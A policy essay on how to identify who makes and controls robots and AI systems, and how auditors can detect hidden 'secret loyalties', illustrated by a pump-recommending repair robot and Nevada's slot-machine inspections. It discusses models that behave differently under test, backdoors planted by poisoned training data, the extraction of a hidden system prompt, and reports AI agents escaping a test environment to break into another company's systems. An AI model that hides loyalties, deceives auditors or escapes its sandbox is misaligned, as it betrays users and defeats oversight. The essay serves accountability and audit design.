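Regulators got Volkswagen to confess because they knew which company to threaten. With a disclosure law, regulators would know which company made a robot before anyone suspected it of lying, and auditors would have a first idea of whose interests to test for. How much the law helps depends on what companies have to reveal.

### What the owner needs to know

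| What the company reveals | What this tells the owner of the washing machine |
|---|---|
| That the repairer is a machine | Nothing new |
| Who made it | Whom to complain to, and whether that firm also sells pumps |
| Who operates it | Who chose the robot and may have written its instructions |
| Who pays for what it says | Whether anyone earns money when it recommends a pump |
| What it is for | How it decides that a pump has failed, and whether selling parts is one of its aims |

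Knowing who is paying and for what purpose would help the owner most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's instructions protected them better than an "AI" label did, yet most new AI laws require only the label.

General consumer law covers hidden payments. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a sales practice as misleading if the trader hides its commercial intent and the context does not make that intent clear. A robot that secretly earned commission on pumps would probably break that rule, but someone would have to discover the commission before the rule could be enforced.

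### Proposals for naming someone responsible

In September 2010, participants at a meeting held by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the rules with commentary. Under the fifth, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Britain registers the keepers of cars but not of cats and dogs, and the group thought robots should be treated like cars. They suggested either a public register or a searchable online licence for each robot, naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired it.

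Under the fourth rule, nobody should design a robot deceptively to exploit vulnerable users. The commentary adds that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it is and "perhaps" what its manufacturer really built it to do. Boden and colleagues report that this rule was the hardest to express. They considered a visible bar code linking to a description of the robot's functions. The rules have no legal force, although a British standard on robot ethics incorporates them.

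According to an excerpt from his 2020 book *The New Laws of Robotics*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wants a stricter duty, under which every robot and AI system would have to indicate its creators, controllers and owners at all times. Listing all three would distinguish the firm that built the repair robot from the chain that sends it out. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* proposes licence plates for robots in public spaces, with a database of owners and operators. Plates would suit a delivery robot on the pavement, but they wouldn't help a household that had bought its own repair robot, because the database would return the household's own name.

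None of these proposals would identify a pump manufacturer that paid the robot's maker to recommend its pumps. Robohub's *The 5 laws of robotics* warns that robots could be extremely effective at advertising, but its remedy is still to identify the owner or operator.

Software agents raise the same problem in online shopping. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare them with human agents, who have a strong reason to say whom they represent because a seller can sue them for the money if they hide that they are buying for someone else. Sellers can't sue software, but payment systems give them some protection, since a shop can insist on a valid card. A restaurant that takes free bookings has no such protection against bots that resell its tables. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent, and suggest that courts may otherwise hold the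 developers liable.

That would tell the shop about the shopper, but the shopper may need protection from the agent. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user has no reason to complain, having got what they asked for. Only disclosure of the deal would reveal the loss, so knowing the names of the agent's maker and operator would not be enough.

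*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system, even a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. Such an identifier might have led Scott Shambaugh to the person behind MJ Rathbun, but that person ran free software on their own computer and could have removed the identifier. The scheme would work better if sites such as GitHub refused agents without one.

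### Identity codes and filings in China

China has gone furthest with physical robots. In May 2026 a standards committee under its industry ministry launched a national platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code. Two characters identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and 17 the individual robot. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that anyone who scans the code with a phone can see the manufacturer, model and production date. This may not be possible everywhere yet, because Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the "ID cards" as still to come.

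Reports also differ on whether companies have to take part. CGTN (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". But Guangming Daily reports that the only standards so far are group standards, which Chinese companies may adopt or ignore, and that officials are still drafting mandatory ones. People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry published a draft plan in August for at least 100 such standards by 2028. The market access rule is therefore better read as an intention than as law.

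By June more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots. CGTN counts more than 500 important companies in the industry, so perhaps a fifth had joined. One was Unitree, which has connected all its robots to the platform, according to *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (Zhou, 2026). A guest who scanned a Unitree G1 would learn who made it, which is usually obvious, but nothing about the data it allegedly sends to remote servers.

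The standard also requires a repairer who replaces a key part to get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest it. This protects the record from tampering, but it could also help a manufacturer shut out independent workshops, as critics accuse Newag of doing with its trains. The scheme covers only humanoids, so a repair robot on wheels would not need a code.

Chinese rules for chatbots make companies disclose more about the model behind a brand name. Since 2024 the internet regulator has told companies whose apps use a registered generative model to display the model's name and filing number. Since September 2025, files of AI-generated content have also had to carry hidden data with the provider's name or code. A Chinese user may therefore learn which model an app uses, while an American company can build a renamed Chinese model into its product without telling anyone.

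### The EU's AI Act

The part of the AI Act that already applies to ordinary chatbots is mostly about revealing that they are machines. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, reports fines of up to €15 million for breaking the transparency rules.

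Neither duty requires a company to name itself, but a distinctive mark could identify it indirectly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models. A mark that only Claude used would identify the maker more reliably than comparing phrases. The European Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties, and a voluntary code covers marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

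The Act's naming rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must put its name and address on the system, its packaging or its documents. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Importers must check that the provider has appointed one and add their own names. For certain listed uses, providers must also enter their names and the systems' intended purposes in an EU database.

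The European Union has postponed most of these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay does not cover the transparency duties. The article on registration is not in the postponed sections either, but it depends on their definition of high risk, so it will presumably have little effect until they apply.

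A company can also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* explains that the Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register, but the legislators refused. They simplified the form instead. The company must still give its name, which outsiders will be able to see, and the system's purpose, but it no longer has to summarise why it considers the system safe enough to be exempt.

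None of these rules would make the repair robot's maker identify itself. Diagnosing washing machines is not a listed use, and under the Omnibus, AI that merely assists users or adds convenience does not have a safety function. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, so even a dangerous robot will come under separate machinery law, which the Commission must extend to AI risks by August 2028. Read literally, the amended Act no longer requires such a robot even to reveal that it is a machine.

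Older product law helps the owner more. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, manufacturers must put their name and their postal and electronic addresses on consumer products, or on the packaging where that isn't possible. An unbranded repair robot would therefore usually be illegal to sell in the EU. But a company that has someone else build a robot and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so the label can give a shop's details instead of the builder's.

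If the producer of a defective product can't be identified, EU liability law lets an injured person claim against the seller, unless the seller names the producer or its own supplier. A new directive explicitly extends these rules to software in products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules give sellers a good reason to know where their robots came from, but they cover injuries and damaged property, not the cost of an unnecessary pump.

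### Bots and robocalls in the United States

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without saying whose it is. Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, applies a similar duty to companion chatbots when a reasonable person might take them for human.

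California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to identifying makers. It requires large providers of generative AI to include their names in hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Legislators set it to take effect in August 2026. The act does not cover text, so a chatbot's advice about a pump would carry no name.

Federal rules on automated phone calls are much older and require more. A caller who uses an artificial or recorded voice must state at the beginning who is responsible for the call. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who had nothing to do with them.

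The identification rule had not made the caller give a name, but investigators traced the calls through the records of the phone companies that had carried them. Within weeks a political consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted responsibility. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The commission also reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, a carrier that had vouched for the false number without proper checks. Kramer had worked for a rival candidate, so his name alone would have suggested that he made the calls to help that candidate. The campaign denied any knowledge of the calls, and Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI.

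### An anonymous model on a platform

Users of Ox Alpha, the model that Z.ai released without its name in August 2026, already knew that it was an AI model, so California's bot law and the EU's duty to reveal that a system is AI would have made no difference. The duty to mark output probably did apply, without any grace period, because Ox Alpha appeared 18 days after the rules took effect, but the mark would not have had to name Z.ai.

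The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, were more demanding. Since August 2025, companies that place such a model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for the summary begins with the provider's name. Most providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, although many that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt. Z.ai did not publish the weights until 26 August. The anonymous release probably did not comply with these rules if a free preview counts as placing a model on the market, which is likely but arguable. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026.

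OpenRouter's own terms let providers stay anonymous. Its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) warns that the company may not "disclose the name or origin of Stealth Providers" if they ask it not to. Users share their data in exchange for access. They must promise that they have every permission needed to share it, which is difficult when the recipient is unknown. Under the agreement, OpenRouter also replaces users' identities with codes and forbids providers to work out who the users are.

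The agreement also makes investigation riskier. It forbids users to reverse-engineer a model, get round its guardrails or publish confidential technical information about its performance. It probably allows users to count the tokens on their own bills, but it may not allow them to get a model to reveal its hidden system prompt, as DEJAN did with Ox Alpha. This version dates from 14 September, after the Ox Alpha preview, so the earlier wording may have differed. But ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that OpenRouter's general terms already referred to a licence for anonymous models in July.

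Even if OpenRouter had to name its providers, users might not learn who made a model. According to the agreement, a provider may have developed the model or licensed it from someone else.

### How well companies comply

The newest of these duties have applied for only a few months, so the best evidence comes from older ones. In 2024 the European Commission reported on a check of 576 social media influencers, who must disclose when someone pays them to promote a product. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently labelled it as advertising. A payment to the maker of a repair robot would be much harder to spot than one to an influencer, who posts in public under a name that regulators can look up.

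A law also achieves little when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because an employer that doesn't rely heavily enough on such a tool has nothing to publish. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which broke the law. The EU's exemption for companies that consider their own systems low-risk could cause a similar problem, although those companies still have to register.

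Voluntary openness has been no more dependable. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index covers well-known companies, and even a high score would not show that a model was loyal to its users.

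Even without a special law on bots, regulators have punished companies whose bots deceived customers. In 2016 the dating site Ashley Madison paid $1.6 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission and several states, including a charge that it used fake profiles of women to lure men into paying for memberships. The regulators could pursue the case because customers knew whom they had paid.

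### Front companies and false names

A pump manufacturer could comply with most naming rules by setting up a company called Home Diagnostics and putting that name on its robots. The EU's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, deal with this by requiring an advertisement to name both its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. No general rule requires the same of robot makers.

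An owner would have trouble finding out who controlled Home Diagnostics. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that public access to registers of companies' true owners violated those owners' privacy, and later legislation reserves access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. In March 2025, the US exempted domestic companies from reporting their true owners to the Treasury. Making importers and sellers liable for products whose makers they cannot trace may work better, because it does not depend on the front company telling the truth.

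A dishonest maker can also use an honest company's name. Anyone can copy a printed code from one robot to another. A chip that holds a secret key is harder to fake. The owner's phone sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the phone checks the signature against the register. This would prove that the chip came from the named manufacturer, but someone could still have changed the robot's software since.

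### Reasons for staying anonymous

Some makers have good reasons to stay anonymous. A company may want developers to judge a new model without being influenced by its brand, and a hobbyist may fear harassment over an agent's embarrassing mistake. The US Supreme Court held in 1995 that the Constitution protects anonymous political leaflets, so a law that forced everyone who runs a political bot to publish their name would face a serious challenge. American courts are more willing to let governments require plain facts in commercial advertising, so a duty to disclose commissions on pumps would be easier to defend in court than a general ban on anonymous bots.

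As a compromise, robots could be registered like cars. Passers-by can see a car's number plate, but only the authorities and people with a good reason can obtain the keeper's name. OpenRouter presumably knew who had supplied Ox Alpha and could have told a regulator. A register would give an injured person someone to sue, but it would not help an owner who has to decide about a pump this afternoon, unless the public entry also disclosed who pays for the robot's recommendations.

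Registers can also become a means of surveillance. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* argues that other countries are unlikely to adopt a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access to their robots. A register that held only the maker's name, the operator and the sources of payment would avoid most of this objection, because it would not need reports from inside anyone's home.

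### Models that someone else has altered

Once a company publishes a model's weights, you can't tell much from the company's name about what later versions will do. Pasquale would require the original creator to limit how a system can change and to build in a record of what influenced it. He would hold anyone who disabled these safeguards responsible for any resulting harm. This could work for a robot with locked hardware, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce for published weights, because a new owner can run them without the software that keeps the record.

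Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A pump manufacturer could train a model to favour its own pumps with far less. If the original training took 10^24 operations and the modification took 10^20, the modification would use one ten-thousandth as much. The manufacturer would still be the provider of the finished robot, so the rules for AI systems could apply to it even though the rules for models did not. The robot's owner would need both names, since the model's developer and the pump manufacturer could each have hidden a loyalty in the robot.

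### From a name to a purpose

Suppose that 40 of 100 brands of repair robot belong to firms that sell parts, and that 20 brands are biased, 18 of them among those 40. An owner who knows nothing about a robot's maker should put the chance of bias at 20%. Learning that the maker sells parts raises it to 45%, and learning that it does not lowers it to about 3%. Knowing the maker's name is therefore useful, but an owner who rejected every robot made by a parts seller would reject 22 honest brands and still trust two biased ones that take secret commissions.

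A rule that made companies state a robot's purpose could close some of this gap if the statement were specific. "Diagnoses faults in household appliances" would be true of both an honest robot and a dishonest one. A more useful rule would make the manufacturer publish any commission it receives and the level of wear at which the robot reports that a pump has failed. The manufacturer could lie about both, but the owner would have a written claim that a second repairer could check against the pump.

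## Auditing arrangements

An auditor can test a robot on behalf of everyone who might buy it, but the most thorough tests need weights, records or staff that only the maker can provide, and a maker with something to hide has good reason to refuse. Auditing can work against such a maker only if the tests need nothing more than a robot bought in a shop, or if the robot cannot be sold until the maker cooperates.

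### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. Black-box access provides only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Full white-box access includes the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

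Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for an audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so questioning it can reveal faults but can't rule them out. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs would make the model more likely to misbehave, and can train a copy further to bring out behaviour that normally stays dormant.

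Internal access might also clear a model of suspicion. If nothing in a chatbot's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot can't be flattering each group's politics. The same reasoning would clear a repair robot whose internal activity contained no information about who supplied the pump, but a robot that orders parts has to represent the supplier somewhere.

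*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that the results necessarily reflect how a system behaves in practice, which is too optimistic if the maker is hostile. Volkswagen's engines behaved differently when their software detected a test, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could send an auditor's questions to a different model.

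*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests a similar trick on small classifiers. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An automated auditor with access to only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Adding access to the model's internals raised its AUC by about 0.19 on average. This helped because many layers of activity are harder to fake consistently than one answer, which is probably true of language models too. The size of the improvement may not carry over to them, since the classifiers took only five numbers as input.

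Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on four language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal activity had an average AUC of 0.90. Those trained on only 100 transcripts and one layer of internal activity averaged 0.92, and deeper layers added very little. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, however, even detectors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67.

Access mattered least when the auditor wanted to know whether a model treated two groups differently, because the outputs already show this. A matched control on pump brands is the same kind of comparison, so an auditor who suspects a robot of favouring one supplier probably needs more visits rather than the weights, provided the robot can't tell which visits are tests.

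Outsiders may have to rely on outputs in any case. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive. Companies also have a legitimate worry about theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that even with a company's own auditors, withholding technical material removes assurance about the model, while full access increases the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the weights remotely without copying them, or giving them a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Both arrangements require a maker that can be identified and located.

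### How Nevada inspects gambling machines

Nevada has decades of experience with machines that make money from their users' losses. A player can't easily tell whether such a machine is rigged. With good play, an unrigged video poker machine deals a royal flush about once in 40,000 hands, but it still has a 5% chance of dealing none in 120,000.

Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval of a new machine. The manufacturer normally has to get a certificate from a registered independent laboratory first. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in any gambling manufacturer or help design machines. If it hires someone from a manufacturer, that person must wait a year before testing anything they worked on there.

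The laboratory reviews the source code and confirms that it produces the software in the machine. It then records a hash of each installed file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The manufacturer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the Board's account of how the machine works is correct. The Board can also require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino.

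Inspection can continue after approval. Nevada's gambling law, in Justia's *2011 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2011), lets the Nevada Gaming Control Board inspect every machine that a licensed casino offers for play. An inspector can hash the installed files and compare the results with the approved hashes. The Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also require machines to check the integrity of their own control programs and to keep a history of at least the last ten games. The Board can order a casino to remove a machine whose approval it has withdrawn, according to Public.Law's *NRS 463.305*.

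The fees are modest. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set a rate of $200 an hour for reviewing a new machine and a minimum deposit of $13,000, which covers 65 hours. For a modification, the Board charges $1,800 per component for the first four hours. The manufacturer pays the laboratory separately, at a price they negotiate.

Nevada's regulators have caught makers cheating. In 1989 they found that American Coin, which ran machines in bars and shops, had rigged video poker machines to withhold top jackpots. Around the same time they made another company, Universal, change machines that chose losing results by chance but then displayed near misses too often. These machines reported every loss correctly but misled players about how close they had come to winning.

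In the Board's worst failure, one of its own programmers, Ronald Harris, used his access to source code in the early 1990s to rig slot machines to pay out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. Ordinary play would almost never have revealed the rigging. He was exposed in 1995 only because an accomplice's $100,000 keno win in Atlantic City aroused suspicion.

A later fraud in American lotteries involved a similar hidden condition. Eddie Tipton, who worked for the association that ran the draws, wrote software that produced predictable numbers on three dates a year if certain other conditions held. An outside firm had audited the software. Comparing the installed files with the audited ones would expose code added after the audit, but not code the auditors had overlooked.

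The hashes also have a weakness. Regulation 14 specifies SHA-1 unless the Board's chair approves another method, and researchers showed in 2017 how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The method requires control over both files, so an outsider can't use it to alter another company's approved program, but a dishonest manufacturer could try to send one version to the laboratory and install the other. The odd-looking data needed to make the hashes match might attract attention during the code review.

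An inspector could confirm that a repair robot in someone's kitchen is running the approved version by checking the hash of its weights, as with a slot machine's program. The rest of Nevada's system for regulating slot machines is harder to copy. The state's laboratories can read a gambling program's source code and calculate its odds, and the program must have a theoretical return of at least 75% of the money wagered. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and no law specifies how worn a pump must be before a robot may condemn it, so a regulator would first have to write that standard.

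Even a precise standard permits whatever it doesn't cover. Nevada requires an electronic card game to match the odds of real cards or disclose the difference, but it allows a slot machine's computer to make the jackpot symbol much rarer than the visible reel suggests. An inspector who makes no mistakes will still approve such a machine.

### Proving what a machine is running

Reproducible builds and Wheeler's double-compiling test suit the ordinary software in a robot, such as the part that controls its camera. They prove that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is free of deceptive instructions. They are little help with a large model's weights, because repeating the training would be extremely expensive and might not give exactly the same numbers.

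Hardware attestation checks which version of a model a computer has loaded. An auditor sends a random number to a chip in the computer, and the chip uses its secret key to sign both the number and a hash of the loaded software. The auditor compares this hash with that of the audited version. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old reply.

If nobody has stolen the key, a correct reply proves that the chip had loaded the audited version at that moment, but not that users' questions go to that computer. The hash must also cover the system prompt, or an operator could add a loyalty there without changing the hash. Someone with physical access to the computer may also be able to steal the key. In October 2025 researchers showed that, with such access, equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secrets from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections. A company that runs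 its own servers always has that access.

Training records can show how a model came to have its weights. A company could save copies of the model at intervals during training and publish hashes of those copies and of the training data. An auditor would later repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. If the company had tampered with one stretch in 1,000 and the auditor repeated 50, the chance of catching it would be 5%.

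Even perfect records prove only that the stated data produced the model. *AI Integrity* cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a company hid 250 such documents among a billion, an inspector who read a million at random would have a 22% chance of seeing one. The records would be more useful once someone had caught the model misbehaving, because investigators could search for related documents and find out who added them.

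### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their staff, records and unreleased models. An audit of one well-behaved product can miss a worse-behaved version that the company supplies to particular customers. The paper defines four levels of assurance and gives rough estimates of the cost.

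| Level | Length and access | Cost | Deliberate deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; mostly outputs | $300,000–$600,000 | Likely to be missed |
| 2 | Months; some internals, records and interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud likely to be missed |
| 3 | Years; all models, data and relevant staff | Possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment found |
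| 4 | Continuous; protected logs and surprise inspections | Possibly several million dollars a year | Designed to find it |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027, and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. For now, auditors can offer only the levels that depend on a fairly honest company, because those that could deal with a dishonest one are still to be developed.

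In practice, auditors can get even less access than level 1. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

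*AI Integrity* deals more directly with secret loyalties. It recommends securing the computers used for training, recording where training data came from, auditing models, and monitoring them in use. It also recommends that the US government organise simulated attacks on AI developers, publish voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing information about threats, and fund research. These measures mainly protect a developer from spies and disloyal employees. If the company's leaders want the loyalty, they may control the logs meant to reveal it. The proposals also cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, so they would not apply to most repair robots.

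Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of them yet law, that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Nevada's system, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such evaluators could look for secret loyalties, but a regulator concerned with dangerous models is unlikely to spend much time on pump commissions.

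### Who pays, and whose tools

Nevada's gaming manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. In an article on the website of BMM, one of these laboratories, a regulator says the Nevada Gaming Control Board's job under this system is to "watch the watchdog". The Board has since promised to rely on laboratories' results "to the fullest extent possible", according to Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*. That speeds up approval but makes a lenient laboratory more dangerous.

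Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may end up approving whatever it submits. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence that this would help. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered.

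The auditor's tools can also be compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier meant to catch harmful requests. It recommends that governments obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, a program from Anthropic. Its code is public, so anyone can check it for bias, but it also needs an AI model to act as the investigator. An auditor examining an Anthropic model would do better to use another company's model for that job and to repeat some of the tests by hand.

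The Ronald Harris case shows that an auditor can be dishonest even when independent of the manufacturer. Having a second team recheck a random sample, as in Gujarat, guards against this too.

### When nobody can find the maker

Under a licensing system, a robot whose maker is unknown can't go on sale. But most products don't need a licence, and a household may already own the robot. The remaining options depend on people who can be found, or on evidence that doesn't come from the maker.

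Importers and shops can pay for an audit or compensate buyers themselves. Suppose each sale of an unneeded pump earns the people behind a robot £40, and random checks expose one such sale in 50. A penalty of more than £2,000 for each exposed sale would make the practice unprofitable. An anonymous maker could ignore the penalty, so the law would have to require the seller to pay it, either directly or from a deposit paid in advance.

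A platform can require an audit without telling the public who made a model. Before listing another anonymous model like Ox Alpha, for example, OpenRouter could require the provider to give the weights to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Users would then know that someone other than the provider had examined the model. The laboratory would also need a way to confirm that the provider was running the audited version.

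The best evidence is the old parts left after each replacement, which a repair chain that operates the robots can easily collect. Testing a few dozen of these parts would probably expose a robot that condemns 5% of sound ones, without anyone having to stage a visit or know who made the robot. A person should remove the parts, because a robot could damage them first. If the chain itself may be profiting from the pumps, a consumer group or insurer should collect the parts instead.

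Another approach is to accept that the robot may be disloyal and restrict what it can do, which *AI Integrity* calls AI control. The owner could let it report a measurement that anyone can repeat, such as the electrical resistance of the pump's motor, and ignore its opinion about what to buy. A fixed checklist that began with cleaning the filter would prevent the most obvious omission. Keeping the robot off the internet, as Nevada does with most gambling machines, would stop it from sending recordings to its maker and from receiving secret signals over the network, although a signal could still reach it through its camera or microphone. None of this suits a companion robot, whose most important claims are about affection and can't be checked by measurement.

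The owner can also ask a second robot. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers, and two companies are unlikely to have planted a loyalty to the same politician. But two makers that both sell pumps have the same reason to lie about them, even if they haven't colluded. A robot from an insurer that pays for repairs would be a better check, since the insurer saves money when the pump isn't replaced.

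Suppose that 30% of pumps are worn and need replacing. The pump seller's robot recommends replacing all of these and 20% of the sound ones. The insurer's robot passes every sound pump and 20% of the worn ones. When both robots recommend replacement, the pump is worn, because the insurer's robot never recommends replacing a sound one. When both pass the pump, it is sound, because the seller's robot never passes a worn one. They disagree on 20% of visits, and the owner needs a human repairer only for those. Real robots would also make some honest mistakes, and the method fails if both run the same secretly loyal model, though fingerprinting might reveal that they share it.

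Finally, the owner can refuse to use the robot. If it charges £20 for a visit, a trustworthy human charges £80, and a needless pump replacement costs £150, the robot is cheaper as long as fewer than 40% of its visits end in a needless replacement. Most dishonest robots would stay below that rate, so an owner who can afford an occasional wasted pump may reasonably keep the robot, but the calculation is different for an unbranded robot with a camera in a child's bedroom.

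The table compares these arrangements when the maker cooperates, when it is known but hostile, and when nobody can identify it.

| Arrangement | Maker cooperative | Maker hostile | Maker unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs | Works for frequent behaviour | Works unless the machine recognises tests | Same, but the auditor must guess who benefits |
| Examining the weights | Possible, though methods are unreliable | Needs a legal order or published weights | Only if someone can copy them from the machine |
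| Inspecting training data and records | Useful | The maker can falsify or omit them | Unavailable |
| Licensing, with hash checks in the field | Works if there is a clear standard | Works if inspectors are honest and the law can block sales | Keeps the machine off the legal market |
| Hardware attestation | Shows which version is running | Weak if the maker has physical access to the chip | Can show that a tested version hasn't changed, if the chip is trustworthy |
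| Testing discarded parts | Works | Works if someone else removes the parts | Works if someone else removes the parts |
| Asking a machine with opposite interests | Rarely needed | Works if the machines are independent | Same, but independence is harder to establish |
| Making sellers and operators pay | Rarely needed | Useful if the maker is abroad | Often the only source of compensation |
| Restricting or refusing the machine | Rarely needed | Works, at the cost of a less useful machine | Works, at the cost of a less useful machine |
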